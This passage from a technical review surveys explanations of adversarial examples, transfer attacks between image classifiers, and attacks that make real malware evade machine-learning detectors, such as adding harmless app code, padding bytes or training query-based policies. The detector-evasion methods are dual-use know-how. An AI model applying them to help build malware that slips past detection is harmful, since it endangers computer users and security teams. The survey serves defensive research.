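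For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so N × d is about 154 million. The real requirement may be lower, because the pixels in an image don't vary independently. The theorem gives only a minimum size, so a larger model won't necessarily be smooth after training. Even if a model has a steep slope somewhere, a particular image may not have an adversarial example nearby. Like the result on data, the theorem explains why robustness is hard to learn but doesn't predict which perturbation will work.

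### Features that share dimensions

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. In this research, a feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "has fur", rather than one of its input values. A layer with 20 dimensions can represent 20 features without overlap by giving each a direction at right angles to the others. If it represents 100, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement "superposition" and the unwanted activation "interference". Interference causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

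Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here, each input value is one feature. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative b also suppresses small positive interference.

Suppose the network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. If their directions are spread as evenly as possible, a bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) implies that two of them typically overlap by about 0.2, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 could raise one feature's reading by 0.1 by changing only that feature. Changing each of the other 99 features by about 0.01 would use the same budget but raise the reading by about 0.2, before b and the ReLU take effect.

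If superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, models with more of it should be easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was active, because a model stores more features when each is rarely active. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs, where the ReLU can remove much of the interference. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

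Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network is less direct, because nobody can observe its true features directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of a network called ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which could mean that those versions had less superposition or that adversarial training made the activity simpler in some other way. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

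Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features in a network. They counted "effective features" from each feature's share of the total activity. Four equally active features count as four, but if one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In networks trained to tell two classes apart, adversarial training raised the count by up to 100%. With ten classes, it lowered the count by up to 60%. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. This contradicts the simple prediction that a network must reduce superposition to become robust, although the count depends on the autoencoder used to identify the features and doesn't directly measure interference between them.

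Adversarial training might reduce superposition by making a model discard the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model discard exactly those 70 at all four settings tested. This is unsurprising because the weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, while the attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the whole input. At the setting where features were active least often, the budget was about 0.9 and an active weak feature had a value of only about 0.19, so the attack could completely overwhelm it.

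The most controlled test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their inputs consisted of amounts of evidence for several classes, and the true class was the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the true class after every attack, which isn't possible with photographs. A linear network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is

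δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ maps the input into the narrow layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means the same direction. Close agreement is to be expected, since the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A stronger result came from widening the layer until every class had its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues then found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class.

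They also tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. Overlap between the class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Some of the higher correlation follows from the layer's size, since ten scores computed from the same two numbers can't vary freely. The correlation also rose in a network without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, when stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions in effective use from 29 to 6.

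### Which explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. The argument from high dimension describes how a perturbation changes the output, while the results on data and model size suggest why ordinary training doesn't prevent it. The relation between noise and distance can hold whatever causes the errors. Interference in the toy model is also a sum of many tiny effects, as in the argument from high dimension.

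The clearest disagreement is about where the sensitivity comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern is non-robust because a small change to the image can reverse it, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. One way to separate these views is to give the network more dimensions without changing the data. This eliminated adversarial examples in the synthetic task but not in the vision transformers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the transformers' robust accuracy stayed low and roughly constant whether the layer was narrow or wide. Superposition in that layer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason those networks were vulnerable, though superposition in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability,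 not that it is necessary.

The experiment with mislabelled images can't settle the disagreement because both accounts can explain it. It does rule out the idea that all perturbations exploit accidental quirks of a single network, since such quirks would not have taught a second network to recognize real cats. Gorton and Lewis can explain the result by supposing that the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. Nakkiran's examples and the random networks show that neither account covers every case. A better test would change the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network while keeping its data and clean accuracy the same, and then measure its robust accuracy. Gorton and Lewis wanted to vary superposition in a real network but had no way to do it.

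## Why an attack built on one model works on another

The experiment with mislabelled images showed that a perturbation computed on one network can contain patterns that another network also learns. A transfer attack relies on this overlap. Its success rate can range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the two models, how the attacker computes the perturbation, and whether the attacker needs a particular error or just any error.

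### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how much an attack on a surrogate raises the loss of the target. Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by about δ·g, which is each change multiplied by the matching element of g and then added up. Under an L2 budget, the best attack on the surrogate moves the full distance ε in the direction of ĝ, so δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Substituting this gives

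rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4, and the cosine is 0.3. The transfer attack then raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by 2.0.

The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to any attack, and the cosine measures how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't matter, because the attacker uses only its direction. An attacker can make up for a poor surrogate with a larger budget. With a cosine of 0.3, matching the white-box attack would take a budget of about 1.7 instead of 0.5, if the approximation still held over that distance.

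Under an L∞ budget, the attacker only needs the surrogate's gradient to have the same signs as the target's. The three-feature classifier used earlier has weights (1.5, −2, 0.5) and gives the original input a score of 0.7. A surrogate with weights (1, −1, −0.5) has the wrong sign for the third feature. With a budget of 0.2, an attack built on this surrogate changes the features by (−0.2, +0.2, +0.2). This lowers the target's score by 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, to 0.1, so the attack fails. It would succeed with a budget of 0.24, while a white-box attack needs only slightly more than 0.175.

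Demontis and colleagues used the full change allowed to the input to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because fooling the target may take a larger change than fooling the surrogate.

The estimate assumes that the loss is linear over the whole perturbation, which would mean that no transfer attack could do better than a white-box attack. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that some do. A gradient attack on the target can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, and a smoother surrogate may lead to a better one.

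Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss depends on the particular examples in its training set. They define it as the variance of the loss at a given input if the surrogate were trained many times on different samples of the same kind of data. Two such surrogates with losses of 0.9 and 1.1 give a variance of 0.01, while losses of 0.2 and 1.8 give 0.64. When the variance is high, a peak in the loss that the attacker finds may result from one particular training set and be absent from the target. The variance isn't part of the formula, but it probably matters because an unstable surrogate's gradient tends to be poorly aligned with the target's.

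### Tests on digits, Android malware and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and never queried the targets. For each type of model, they compared a simpler version with a more complex one, usually created by changing the strength of regularization, which penalizes complexity during training.

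The simpler surrogates had more stable losses and produced attacks that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the training images. The cosine between the gradients also correlated with how close a transfer attack's error rate came to that of a white-box attack. Among targets of the same type, the simpler version had shorter gradients and was harder to fool. But gradient lengths can't be compared between types of model. A logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

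Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no useful gradient, but attacks computed on other models easily fooled them. One tree distinguished the digits 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack changed the tree's output by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

The same pattern held for detectors of Android malware, where the attack could add up to 30 features to each malicious app. The random forests were much more robust here, because changing a few features rarely affects all the trees. The experiment altered lists of features rather than the apps themselves, so it did not show that an attacker could build working apps with those features. The paper's face recognition test covered only poisoning, not evasion, and found no significant difference between simple and complex surrogates, possibly because the training sets were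 small.

### Techniques that raise transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive comparison of transfer attacks, a benchmark reported in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They altered 1,000 ImageNet-style images under an L∞ budget of 16/255. In most tests the surrogate was ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and the attack took ten steps. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, all research models with no special defence. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, averaged over each group of targets.

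| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten gradient steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing (DIM) | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| Attack on internal features (BFA) | 98.4% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Search for flat peaks (MEF) | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
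| Retrained surrogate (DRA) | 94.3% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on every other network. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate, and most techniques for improving transfer are ways to avoid it.

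**Momentum.** The attacker keeps a running total m of the gradients and moves by the sign of the total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁, then x' ← x' + α · sign(m)

Here g is the surrogate's gradient at the current step, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and μ controls how much weight earlier steps keep. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is +0.4, then −0.1, then +0.3, the plain attack reverses direction at the second step. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. A brief reversal is more likely than a persistent direction to come from a quirk of the surrogate.

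**Flat peaks.** The target's loss has a somewhat different shape from the surrogate's, so an attack is more likely to transfer if the surrogate's loss is also high at nearby points. For example, a peak where the loss reaches 4 and stays above 3.5 nearby is safer than one where it reaches 5 but falls to 1 a short distance away. To find flat peaks, the attacker averages gradients from random points around the current input. MEF, the best method of this kind in the benchmark, goes further and tries to raise the loss at the nearby points where it is lowest.

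**Random transformations.** The attacker averages the loss over randomly resized, padded or shifted copies of the image to find a perturbation that doesn't depend on exactly how the surrogate processes the image. Athalye and colleagues used a similar method to make an object adversarial from many angles. Stronger methods transform parts of the image separately. One that shuffles and rotates blocks fooled the transformers on 77% of images, compared with 40.5% for random resizing of the whole image.

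**Ensembles of surrogates.** The attacker can also average the losses of several surrogates. This helps because the errors in their gradients partly cancel. Suppose each surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, all the gradients have the same length, and they have nothing in common except the part they share with the target. The average of K such gradients then has a cosine of

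0.3 / √(0.09 + 0.91/K)

With four surrogates this is 0.53, so the target's loss in the earlier example rises by about 1.1 instead of 0.6. Adding real surrogates helps less, because they also share quirks that the target lacks. Wang and colleagues found that attacks built on an ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled the transformers on 54.4% of images, compared with 22.8% for attacks built on ResNet-50 alone.

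They also conclude that equal weights are worse than weights adjusted during the attack, but their own results hardly support this. Of the four adjusted methods they cite, the best reached 55.3% on the transformers and the worst 39.7%. A different method, which sampled many variants of the surrogate, reached 71%.

**Internal features.** Networks with different final layers may still detect similar things in their middle layers. Some attacks therefore try to disrupt these internal features instead of the final output:

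1. Mask random parts of the image many times and compute how strongly each feature in a middle layer supports the correct class.
2. Average the results, so that only features that matter consistently receive a large weight.
3. Change the image to suppress the features with the largest weights.

The choice of weights has a large effect. The original version of this method, FIA, fooled the transformers on 24.7% of images, barely more than momentum alone. BFA, which computes the weights differently and treats helpful and harmful features separately, fooled them on 73.5%.

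The attacker can also alter the surrogate, since its accuracy doesn't matter. One approach changes how gradients flow backwards through the network, for example by giving more weight to connections that skip layers. DRA instead retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the directions in which images of a class become more or less typical.

### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Wang and colleagues found that some of these methods' claimed improvements over earlier work don't hold under equal conditions. For example, AI-FGTM fooled the seven unseen networks on an average of 31.5% of images, compared with 54.6% for the older VMI-FGSM and 34.3% for plain momentum. Some papers on input transformations had compared their methods only with attacks that don't transform the input, which made the improvement look larger.

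Details of the test can also change the result. Newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones, so "ResNet-50" may be a harder target in one paper than in another. Some researchers evaluate perturbations with fractional pixel values, though an attacker usually has to save the image in a format that rounds them. The benchmark gives every untargeted attack ten steps, but many recent attacks compute several gradients at each step, so part of the best methods' advantage may come from extra computation.

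The benchmark has two other weaknesses. Its overall averages include results on the surrogate, where most attacks succeed almost every time. For ensembles this adds four results near 100%, so the figures above leave out the surrogates. Its success rates also include errors that the targets make without any attack. Against an adversarially trained network, the plain ten-step attack had a success rate of 39.7%, and the version with momentum had 40.6%. Most of these errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. OPS and DRA reached 60.9% and 70.8% on the same network, so they caused many new errors.

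### Targeted transfer

Making an unknown model give a particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. Suppose the target gives an image of a dog scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat". The attacker uses a surrogate to compute a perturbation meant to produce "cat". On the target, the perturbation lowers the "dog" score to 2 and raises the "cat" score to 2.5, but "wolf" stays at 3, so the target answers "wolf". The attack has failed as a targeted attack, although it would count as a successful untargeted one. For a targeted attack to work, the two models have to respond similarly to changes that make an image look more like a cat, not just to changes that make it look less like a dog.

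In the benchmark, a simple targeted attack on an ensemble succeeded more than 98% of the time against three of the convolutional networks but less than 1% of the time against every transformer. The untargeted version fooled the same transformers on 32% to 68% of images. Another targeted attack, built on ResNet-50, succeeded on every image against that network but on only 0.9% to 13.6% of images against the seven others.

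Better methods narrow the gap considerably. The most successful, L2T, learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step. It produced the attacker's chosen class on 41.5% of images for the network that was hardest to fool and 93.6% for the easiest of the seven. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks need their own designs and name a different method as the best, but in their results L2T beat that method on all seven networks.

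All but one of the targeted attacks succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained network. The exception, OPS, succeeded on 45.2%, although it managed only 13% to 34% against the undefended networks. Wang and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and someone should replicate it before drawing conclusions from it.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Attacks built on a model trained to resist them can transfer better than attacks built on an ordinary model. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network designs. It tested untargeted attacks computed on four small designs against eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of altered images that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

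| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks built on ordinary surrogates, by 35 percentage points against adversarially trained targets and by 6 against ordinary ones. If a defender tests an adversarially trained model only with attacks from ordinary surrogates, the model will look much safer than it is.

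Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that many models share, such as an animal's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on texture. A perturbation computed on a robust network would then disrupt features that other networks also use. Their direct evidence is a few maps showing which pixels influenced the output, but the explanation fits the gradient account, since shared features would make the gradients more similar. It also fits the results of Demontis and colleagues, whose best surrogates were the ones that were harder to fool.

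Awad and colleagues trained the networks against perturbations of up to 2/255 and then attacked them with a budget of 16/255, eight times as large, so the low accuracies don't mean that adversarial training failed at its purpose. A white-box attack with a budget of 5/255 had already reduced the accuracy of every adversarially trained network to between 3% and 13%. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing surrogates, but it doesn't measure how well attacks transfer within the budget a defence is meant to withstand.

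Awad and colleagues see a risk to the whole ecosystem because better protection for one model can help attackers against others. The severity of that risk depends on how hard it is to obtain good surrogates. An attacker can already train one or download one of the 36 adversarially trained networks that Awad and colleagues released.

### Classifiers with hand-designed features

Adversarial examples might transfer between neural networks because the networks are built alike. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) with classifiers that use a histogram of oriented gradients, where a gradient is a change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In this older method, software counts the directions of edges in each small region of the image and passes the counts to a classifier. The counts discard much of the fine detail,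 so they might have removed the perturbation too.

Hsain and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 4/255 on a neural network, using CIFAR-10 images. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, lowered accuracy by 17% to 59% of its original value, depending on the classifier and its settings. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 59.8%. PGD lowered it only to 73.0%, and did less damage than the single-step attack in every configuration. The same overfitting appears in the benchmark, where one step also transferred better than ten.

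The size of these drops is less certain. Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy on the same images they had used to train the classifiers. In cross-validation, which tests on images left out of training, the four conventional classifiers labeled only 23% to 41% of unaltered images correctly. One of the four labels an image by finding the most similar training images, so a test image from the training set matches itself exactly, and any change to it can spoil that match. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the drop came from the surrogate's gradient. The experiment shows that hand-designed features don't block transfer, but because it used only one surrogate and one training run, it gives only a rough idea of how strongly the attack transfers.

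### Shared backbones, pretraining and data

To find out which similarities matter most, researchers need many models that differ in one respect at a time. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, built such a set of 60 detectors of manipulated face images. They combined six backbones (the main network design), two kinds of pretraining (general images or face recognition) and five sets of training data. They then used each detector to alter 2,000 fake images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested whether the other 59 would accept the altered images as genuine.

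They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for testing robustness, and a second attack that combined the Carlini-Wagner margin with small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both worked almost perfectly on the detectors they were computed on. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate on other detectors when the remaining characteristics were matched.

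| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four characteristics helped, but their order of importance depended on the attack. AutoAttack transferred best between detectors with the same backbone, while the attack with transformations depended more on the detectors' training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, although they didn't compare the detectors' gradients directly. They trained each detector only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

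Developers often start from a published pretrained network and train it further on their own data. An attacker who starts from the same network gets a better surrogate, even if the developers keep their data secret.

### Weak transfer and robustness

When an attack from one surrogate fails, the target may be robust or the surrogate may be unsuitable, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. With ε = 0.5, the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.6 for a target with gradient length 4 and a cosine of 0.3, and the same rise for a target with gradient length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8. A white-box attack would raise the loss by 2.0 on the first target but by only 0.75 on the second.

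A low average success rate across surrogates can hide how many images are vulnerable to at least one attack. Mamede and colleagues found that the average success rate between different deepfake detectors was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the attack with transformations. When they counted an image as vulnerable if at least one altered version of it, from any surrogate or attack, fooled the target, 96.4% of the images were vulnerable on average. The figure was still 64.5% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or were trained on all of its manipulated training images.

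This large increase comes partly from the number of attempts. Under the stricter rule, each image had 60 or 80 altered versions. If each version had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 60 would work about 70% of the time. Real successes overlap more, since some images are easy to alter and others are hard. An attacker also doesn't know which version will work, so reaching 64.5% would require submitting them one by one and seeing each verdict. A defender can prevent some of these successes by limiting repeated attempts. The stricter rule also allowed surrogates with the same pretraining, which the study found to be a major advantage.

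A defender can't test against every surrogate, so they have to choose which ones to use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using some that are similar to the target and some that are not. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. They suggest a score of about 0.55 or more for the similar group and 0.35 or less for the dissimilar one, with at least one surrogate from each group and preferably five or more in total.

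Cox and Bunzel haven't tested the proposal. The deepfake results suggest that one similarity score may not be enough, because a surrogate that suits one attack may be poor for another. The results on adversarial training are another reason to include robust surrogates, whatever their score. Even if every attack tested fails, a white-box attack or one built on an untried surrogate may still succeed.

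## Malware classifiers: making a change that leaves the file working

Most malware classifiers use features that software computes from a file. An attacker may know exactly which features to change and still have no way to build a working program with those changes. With a digital image, the attacker can set every pixel directly, so any perturbation within the valid range gives a usable picture.

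### From features back to a file

In malware research, the feature space is the set of numbers a model computes from files, and the problem space is the set of files themselves. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attacker needs to get from features back to a file. The software φ turns a file z into its features x. A feature-space attack finds a δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ. The attacker then needs a file z' with φ(z') = x + δ, but φ has no inverse, because many files have the same features and some combinations of features belong to no file. For example, no program can contain 50 strings of text with a combined length of 20 characters. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, therefore accepts gradient attacks on hand-designed features only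 if the attacker can carry out the changes in a real file.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a realistic attack:

- The attacker has edits that can produce the new file. Often these only add content.
- The program still does what it did before.
- The file looks plausible to an analyst who opens it.
- The change survives preprocessing, such as software that strips out unused code before classification.

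An extended version of the paper (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last condition with "absent artifacts", meaning that the edit should leave no traces that would reveal the attack.

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to run tests, which can suggest that a program's behavior is unchanged but can't prove it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the researchers who developed existing attacks on detectors of malicious network traffic had not checked whether the altered traffic could still do harm. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, points out that such checks are resource-intensive because they usually require running each altered program in an isolated environment, and that a search may end without a variant that both works and evades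 detection.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evasive file can exist only if there is also an evasive feature change within the limits that real files place on features. A defender who could rule out every such change would therefore also rule out evasive files. But an evasive feature change guarantees an evasive file only if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change exactly, as they can with the pixels of a digital image.

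### Side effects of an edit

An edit to a program usually changes more features than the attacker intended. Adding a call to a system function, for instance, may also require valid arguments and the library that contains the function. Pierazzi and colleagues call the additional changes "side-effect features" and write them as η:

φ(z') = x + δ + η

Suppose a linear classifier flags any app with a score above zero, and a malicious app scores 0.5. A feature common in harmless apps has a weight of −0.6, so adding it alone would lower the score to −0.1 and the app would pass. But the code that adds this feature also adds two others, with weights of +0.3 and −0.1, so the score falls only to 0.1 and the classifier still flags the app.

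Suppose the app already had the feature with the weight of +0.3. If the classifier records only whether a feature is present, adding it again changes nothing, so the same code would lower the score to −0.2. The same edit can therefore work on one app and fail on another, and the attacker often can't tell whether it will work without trying it. The gradient doesn't determine the side effects, so they may help the attack or undo it, which gives attackers another reason to aim for a comfortable margin.

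### Why unused content can change the verdict

A static classifier examines a file without running it. In training, it learns which features tend to occur in malicious and harmless files, but not which parts of a file affect what the program does. Content that the program never uses can therefore affect the classification as much as content it does use.

Suppose 60 KB of a 200 KB malicious program is encrypted, or 30%, and a classifier treats a high share of encrypted data as suspicious. Adding 100 KB of ordinary text that the program never reads would lower the share to 20% without changing the malicious code. The same reasoning applies to adding words or function names typical of harmless software, such as the keywords that Biggio and colleagues added to malicious PDFs.

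A defender can try to remove unused content before classification. This works when the content is easy to recognize, such as a permission that an app requests but never uses. It is harder when the content is real code, because analysis software can't always determine whether the program will run it. Another option is a classifier whose malware score can only rise when a file gains features. Pierazzi and colleagues note that a Windows version of this design lost 13% of its detection rate on average and raised many false alarms.

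### What the attacker can change in each kind of detector

| Detector | What it examines | What the attacker can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-byte network | Every byte of the file | Bytes that don't affect how the program runs | Preprocessing may remove them |
| Tree model on static features | Statistics and header fields | Features, but only through edits to the file | One edit moves several features, and some features must agree with each other |
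| Android classifier | Permissions, function calls, web addresses and other components | Mostly additions | Side effects |
| Behaviour-based detector | What the program does when it runs | Extra actions, or other ways to reach the same goal | The program still has to do its harm |

Raw-byte networks give the attacker the most direct control. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack in which Kolosnjaji and colleagues added bytes to the end of Windows programs to fool MalConv, a network that takes in a whole file. The added bytes did not change the program's own code and had no side effects. The attacker needed full access to the network. Bytes can't change by arbitrary amounts, so the attack chose the values that came closest to the direction of the gradient. A scanner that removed redundant bytes during preprocessing would have removed the perturbation too, a weakness that Kolosnjaji and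 colleagues discussed but did not solve.

### A tree model and a 52.9% success rate

Many malware detectors combine decision trees and use a fixed list of static features. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked such a model using EMBER2018, a public collection of Windows programs. They took 9,693 files for training and 1,195 for testing, about half of them malicious, and described each file with 30 numbers, such as its size, its average string length and the number of libraries it uses. The target was a random forest of 200 trees, and the surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's classifications.

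The fast gradient sign method had a reported success rate of 52.9% when each number was allowed to move by 0.15 standard deviations. This result is too limited to show that more than half of all malware would get past the forest.

| | Unaltered | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Files classified correctly | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| Malicious files detected | 89.3% | 47.5% |

Alevcan and colleagues counted every misclassified file as a successful attack, including those the forest already got wrong. The forest misclassified 11.8% of files without any attack, although their results list the success rate on unaltered files as zero. The attack added 41.1 percentage points of error. With the smallest budget they tried, 0.01 standard deviations, the reported success rate was 18.9%, of which only 7.1 percentage points were new errors.

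The 52.9% also includes harmless files that the forest mistook for malware, which doesn't help a malware author. The forest missed 52.5% of malicious files after the attack, so its error rate on harmless files must have been about the same, and roughly half of the reported successes were false alarms. The detection rate for malicious files is a better measure of evasion, and it fell by 41.8 points.

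Alevcan and colleagues altered the 30 numbers describing each file but, as they acknowledge, never built the corresponding files. Some of the numbers are yes-or-no flags, such as whether a file has a digital signature, and a flag can't change by a fraction. Others depend on each other, such as the mean and maximum of the same byte counts. Alevcan and colleagues call their result an upper bound on what an attacker could do with real files. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within 0.15 standard deviations, since added content can change a file's size by much more than that. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

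The forest was also a weak target. Its precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about one in eight harmless files before the attack, which would make it useless on an ordinary computer. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the tree model released with the newer EMBER2024 dataset detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The comparison between attacks is more convincing. With the same budget, ten steps of PGD succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the single step. This fits the earlier evidence that extra steps can overfit to the surrogate. PGD's changes were about 22% shorter in L2 length, but this appears to explain little of the gap. With a budget of 0.20, PGD made changes about as long as those of the single-step attack at 0.15, and its success rate was still only 45.2%.

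Alevcan and colleagues also combined several measures into a "resilience index", where a higher value means a more robust target. They report 55.0 for the single-step attack and 49.8 for PGD, although the single-step attack fooled the forest more often and their own formula gives the opposite order.

### Android apps that still install and start

Pierazzi and colleagues built real apps to evade DREBIN, a linear classifier that records whether each of 10,000 features is present in an app. Their data consisted of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. The attacker, who knew everything about the classifier, took pieces of working code from harmless apps and added them to malicious ones, choosing pieces that lowered the malware score even after counting their side effects. Some pieces carried a feature typical of harmless apps but raised the score overall because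 the surrounding code looked suspicious.

The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps, and DREBIN detected 5,330 of them. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only those, and succeeded on 100% of the apps that the software managed to build. That figure excludes apps it failed to build because of errors in a research tool, so the success rate over all detected apps was lower. Most edits took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than about 33 minutes.

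The evidence that the apps still worked is good but incomplete. The added code never runs, so it shouldn't affect the malicious code. Pierazzi and colleagues also installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, but they did not test every function.

They got the same result with a hardened version of DREBIN, which looks more robust because an attacker has to change more features to evade it. But the apps that evaded it did not differ much in size and other statistics from those that evaded the original, because one piece of code can contain many features. The number of changed features therefore overestimates the extra effort for the attacker.

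### Transferring a policy instead of finished samples

Few attackers know a detector as completely as Pierazzi and colleagues assumed. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who sees only whether the detector labels an app malicious or benign. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. The program learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the current state of the app. REPLICANT's policy can either add another piece of code from a harmless app or submit the app to the detector. During training, it receives a reward for evading the detector and a small penalty for each edit and each failed submission.

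The attacker trains the policy on a surrogate and can then either use finished samples in an ordinary transfer attack or run the policy against the target, with up to 20 queries per app. If a submission fails, the policy adds more code before trying again.

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, seven types of detector and three feature sets, which ranged in size from 379 to 11,912. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate samples of apps and tested 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. The table gives the share of malicious apps that evaded the target.

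| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy | Average queries used by the policy | Finished samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of training apps only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Training period | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Architecture | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
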